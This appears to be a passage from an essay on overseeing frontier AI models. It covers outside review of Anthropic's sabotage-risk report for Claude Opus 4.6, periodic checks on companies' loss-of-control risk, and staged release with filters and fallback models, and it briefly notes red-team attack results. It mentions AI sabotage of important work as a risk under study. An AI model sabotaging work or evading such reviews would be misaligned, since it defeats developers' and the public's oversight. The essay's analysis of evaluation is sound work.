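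A developer can show outside reviewers more than the redacted version of a risk report. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the full, unredacted text of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage important work, along with other materials. METR published its review in March, a month after the version of the report it had read. Reviewers with this access can at least tell the public whether the redactions hide a weak argument.

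The best remedy is probably continuing access, so that evaluators don't have to start again with each model. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced plans to assess whole companies periodically for the risk that they lose control of their AI. This suits internal models better than a check tied to a launch. It still depends on companies' cooperation, and evaluators who work inside a company for long periods may become reluctant to risk their access.

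The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. A subpoena would overcome a refusal to share evidence. But legislators would need experts to interpret the evidence, and a leak could give competitors the research methods that Anthropic wanted to protect.

### Would release under monitoring teach more?

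Given these weaknesses, a developer may learn less from some further tests than from a careful release. Real users have many different goals and try things no tester would think of, which is how they discovered step-by-step prompting.

Testing before release can also miss rare failures because it covers far fewer sessions than public use. Suppose a serious failure happens once in a million sessions. A team that runs 10,000 test sessions has only a 1% chance of seeing it, while a product with a million sessions a day will produce about one case a day. If the developer notices the case and can repair the damage, it learns about a failure that years of testing might have missed.

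METR's review of the February report gives this view some support. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field.

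Many people would notice if an AI model took over the research in a whole field, so the absence of reports is good evidence that this hasn't happened. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of rare attacks, which people plan in secret and which may not happen for years even when the risk is high.

Developers stage releases to try to learn from real use without taking the whole risk. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), its June announcement of the two versions, Anthropic said it had deliberately made Fable's filters cautious and expected them to catch some harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Real use then gave Anthropic evidence about which requests it was blocking unnecessarily.

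Filters limit what a developer can learn from public use about the abilities it worries about most. When a question triggered Fable 5's filters, a fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Public use could therefore reveal a lot about the filters and about ordinary tasks, but much less about what the full model would do for an attacker. paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on its fallback model. Approved Mythos users see more of the full model, but they are few, and Anthropic chose them because they were unlikely to misuse it.

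Learning from release makes the most sense for failures that are common enough to notice and mild enough to repair, such as bad advice or filters that block doctors. With new biological weapons or attacks that could disable a power grid, the first serious failure could do too much harm, so developers have to rely on tests and wide safety margins, even though both are imperfect.

A developer could decide in advance how much use it needs to see before it widens access. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the developer needs about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A session count would be a better basis for widening access than a fixed number of weeks, as long as the first users resemble the later ones and monitoring detects the failure when it happens.
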